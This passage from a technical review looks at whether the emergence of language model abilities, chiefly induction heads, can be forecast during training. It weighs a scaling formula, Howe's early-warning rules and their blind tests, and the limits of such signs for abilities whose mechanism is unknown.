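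One can also estimate the time from the training settings alone. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, $B$ is the number of sequences per step and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predictions and observations, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference.

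A high correlation over such a wide range still allows sizeable errors. For example, the formula gives about 390 steps for Pythia's settings (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), but Howe found no induction heads in Pythia at step 512 and strong ones at the next public snapshot, step 1,000.

The formula also gives the same answer for every seed, so it can't explain differences between runs with the same settings. In Howe's 30 runs, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Once the previous-token pattern reaches a set strength, the forecasting rule predicts that induction will appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe used half the runs to set the width of this interval, and the prediction was correct for the other 15.

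The rank correlation of 0.977 makes the result sound more dramatic than it is, because the runs didn't differ much. A constant guess of the midpoint, step 6,525, would have been off by at most 875 steps. The forecast is clearly better, with an interval only 300 steps wide, but the midpoint guess was already fairly good. The loss threshold ranked the runs just as well but gave far less notice, and Howe chose the best threshold after seeing the runs.

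Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new configurations. With a wider model and less repetition in the text, the interval was correct for all 10 runs. With a different artificial language, it was correct for 9 of 10. The rule produced no false alarms in six further runs, three per configuration, where induction couldn't form.

The simple rule failed in a language designed to make it fail. There, the token before the current one affects what comes next, so a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. Howe trained ten models that could not learn induction, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten. A stricter rule also required a slight improvement in copying at the same check. It raised no false alarms, ranked ten successful runs in exactly the right order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the stricter rule before these runs, which makes the result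 more convincing, although ten runs are few.

The fixed delay of 975 steps didn't hold in general either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came a median of 84% of the way to emergence, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a multiple of the alarm step. If the alarm comes at step $t$, induction should appear between $1.11t$ and $1.36t$. This prediction was correct for all 5 runs at a new learning rate.

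But the new interval is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to 7,500, which is not much narrower than the whole range in the original 30 runs. The multiple is useful when the training speed changes, but it is little help in predicting which of several otherwise identical runs will learn first.

The blind tests and detailed account of failed predictions strengthen the study. But Howe recorded the predictions in a personal code repository, not with an independent registry, and all the forecasts are for two-layer models and one well-understood ability. Howe found the same order of events in Pythia and two generations of OLMo, with the previous-token pattern appearing before induction, but those models can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds. The ten-seed Pythia runs probably can't either, because their snapshots also skip from step 512 to step 1,000,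 and induction seems to appear between those steps.

### Abilities whose mechanism is unknown

For most abilities, nobody knows which internal change to watch for. To use the same approach, a developer would need a test that shows when the ability has appeared and an internal change that reliably comes before it. Researchers could look for such a change in a smaller model that already has the ability, but studying only the finished model may not be enough. On the indirect-object task, Dahiya and Blondin found that the head that suppresses the wrong name at the end of training did almost nothing early on, when other heads determined the model's answer.

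The developer would also need several runs to learn how long after the sign the ability appears, and runs in which the ability can't form, to measure false alarms. Howe could prevent induction from forming by removing repetition from the text or using only one layer. Preventing deception or malware writing would require knowing which training data the ability depends on. Each run would also be expensive at a realistic size, and the developer would have to repeat the checks after any change that affects how quickly models learn.

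Even a reliable sign might give little time to act. If the 84% figure held for an ability that appears 60 days into training, the sign would appear about nine days before the ability.

A warning sign that works for any ability would avoid much of this work, but Howe tried to find one and failed. Howe studied grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. A statistic of the network's internals, computed without labelled examples, seemed to predict generalization 34,200 steps in advance. In a confirmation test, however, it gave false alarms in runs that never generalized, and it was largely responding to changes Howe had made to the training.

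*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that breaks changes in the loss into separate parts and groups the examples that improve together. On artificial arithmetic and English text, it found abrupt improvements that were hidden in the smooth total loss, and nobody had to name the skills first. Researchers could use it to learn which abilities appeared in a small model and when, then look for earlier signs of each. But POLCA detects a breakthrough from the improvement itself, so it can't predict an ability that no model has yet gained.
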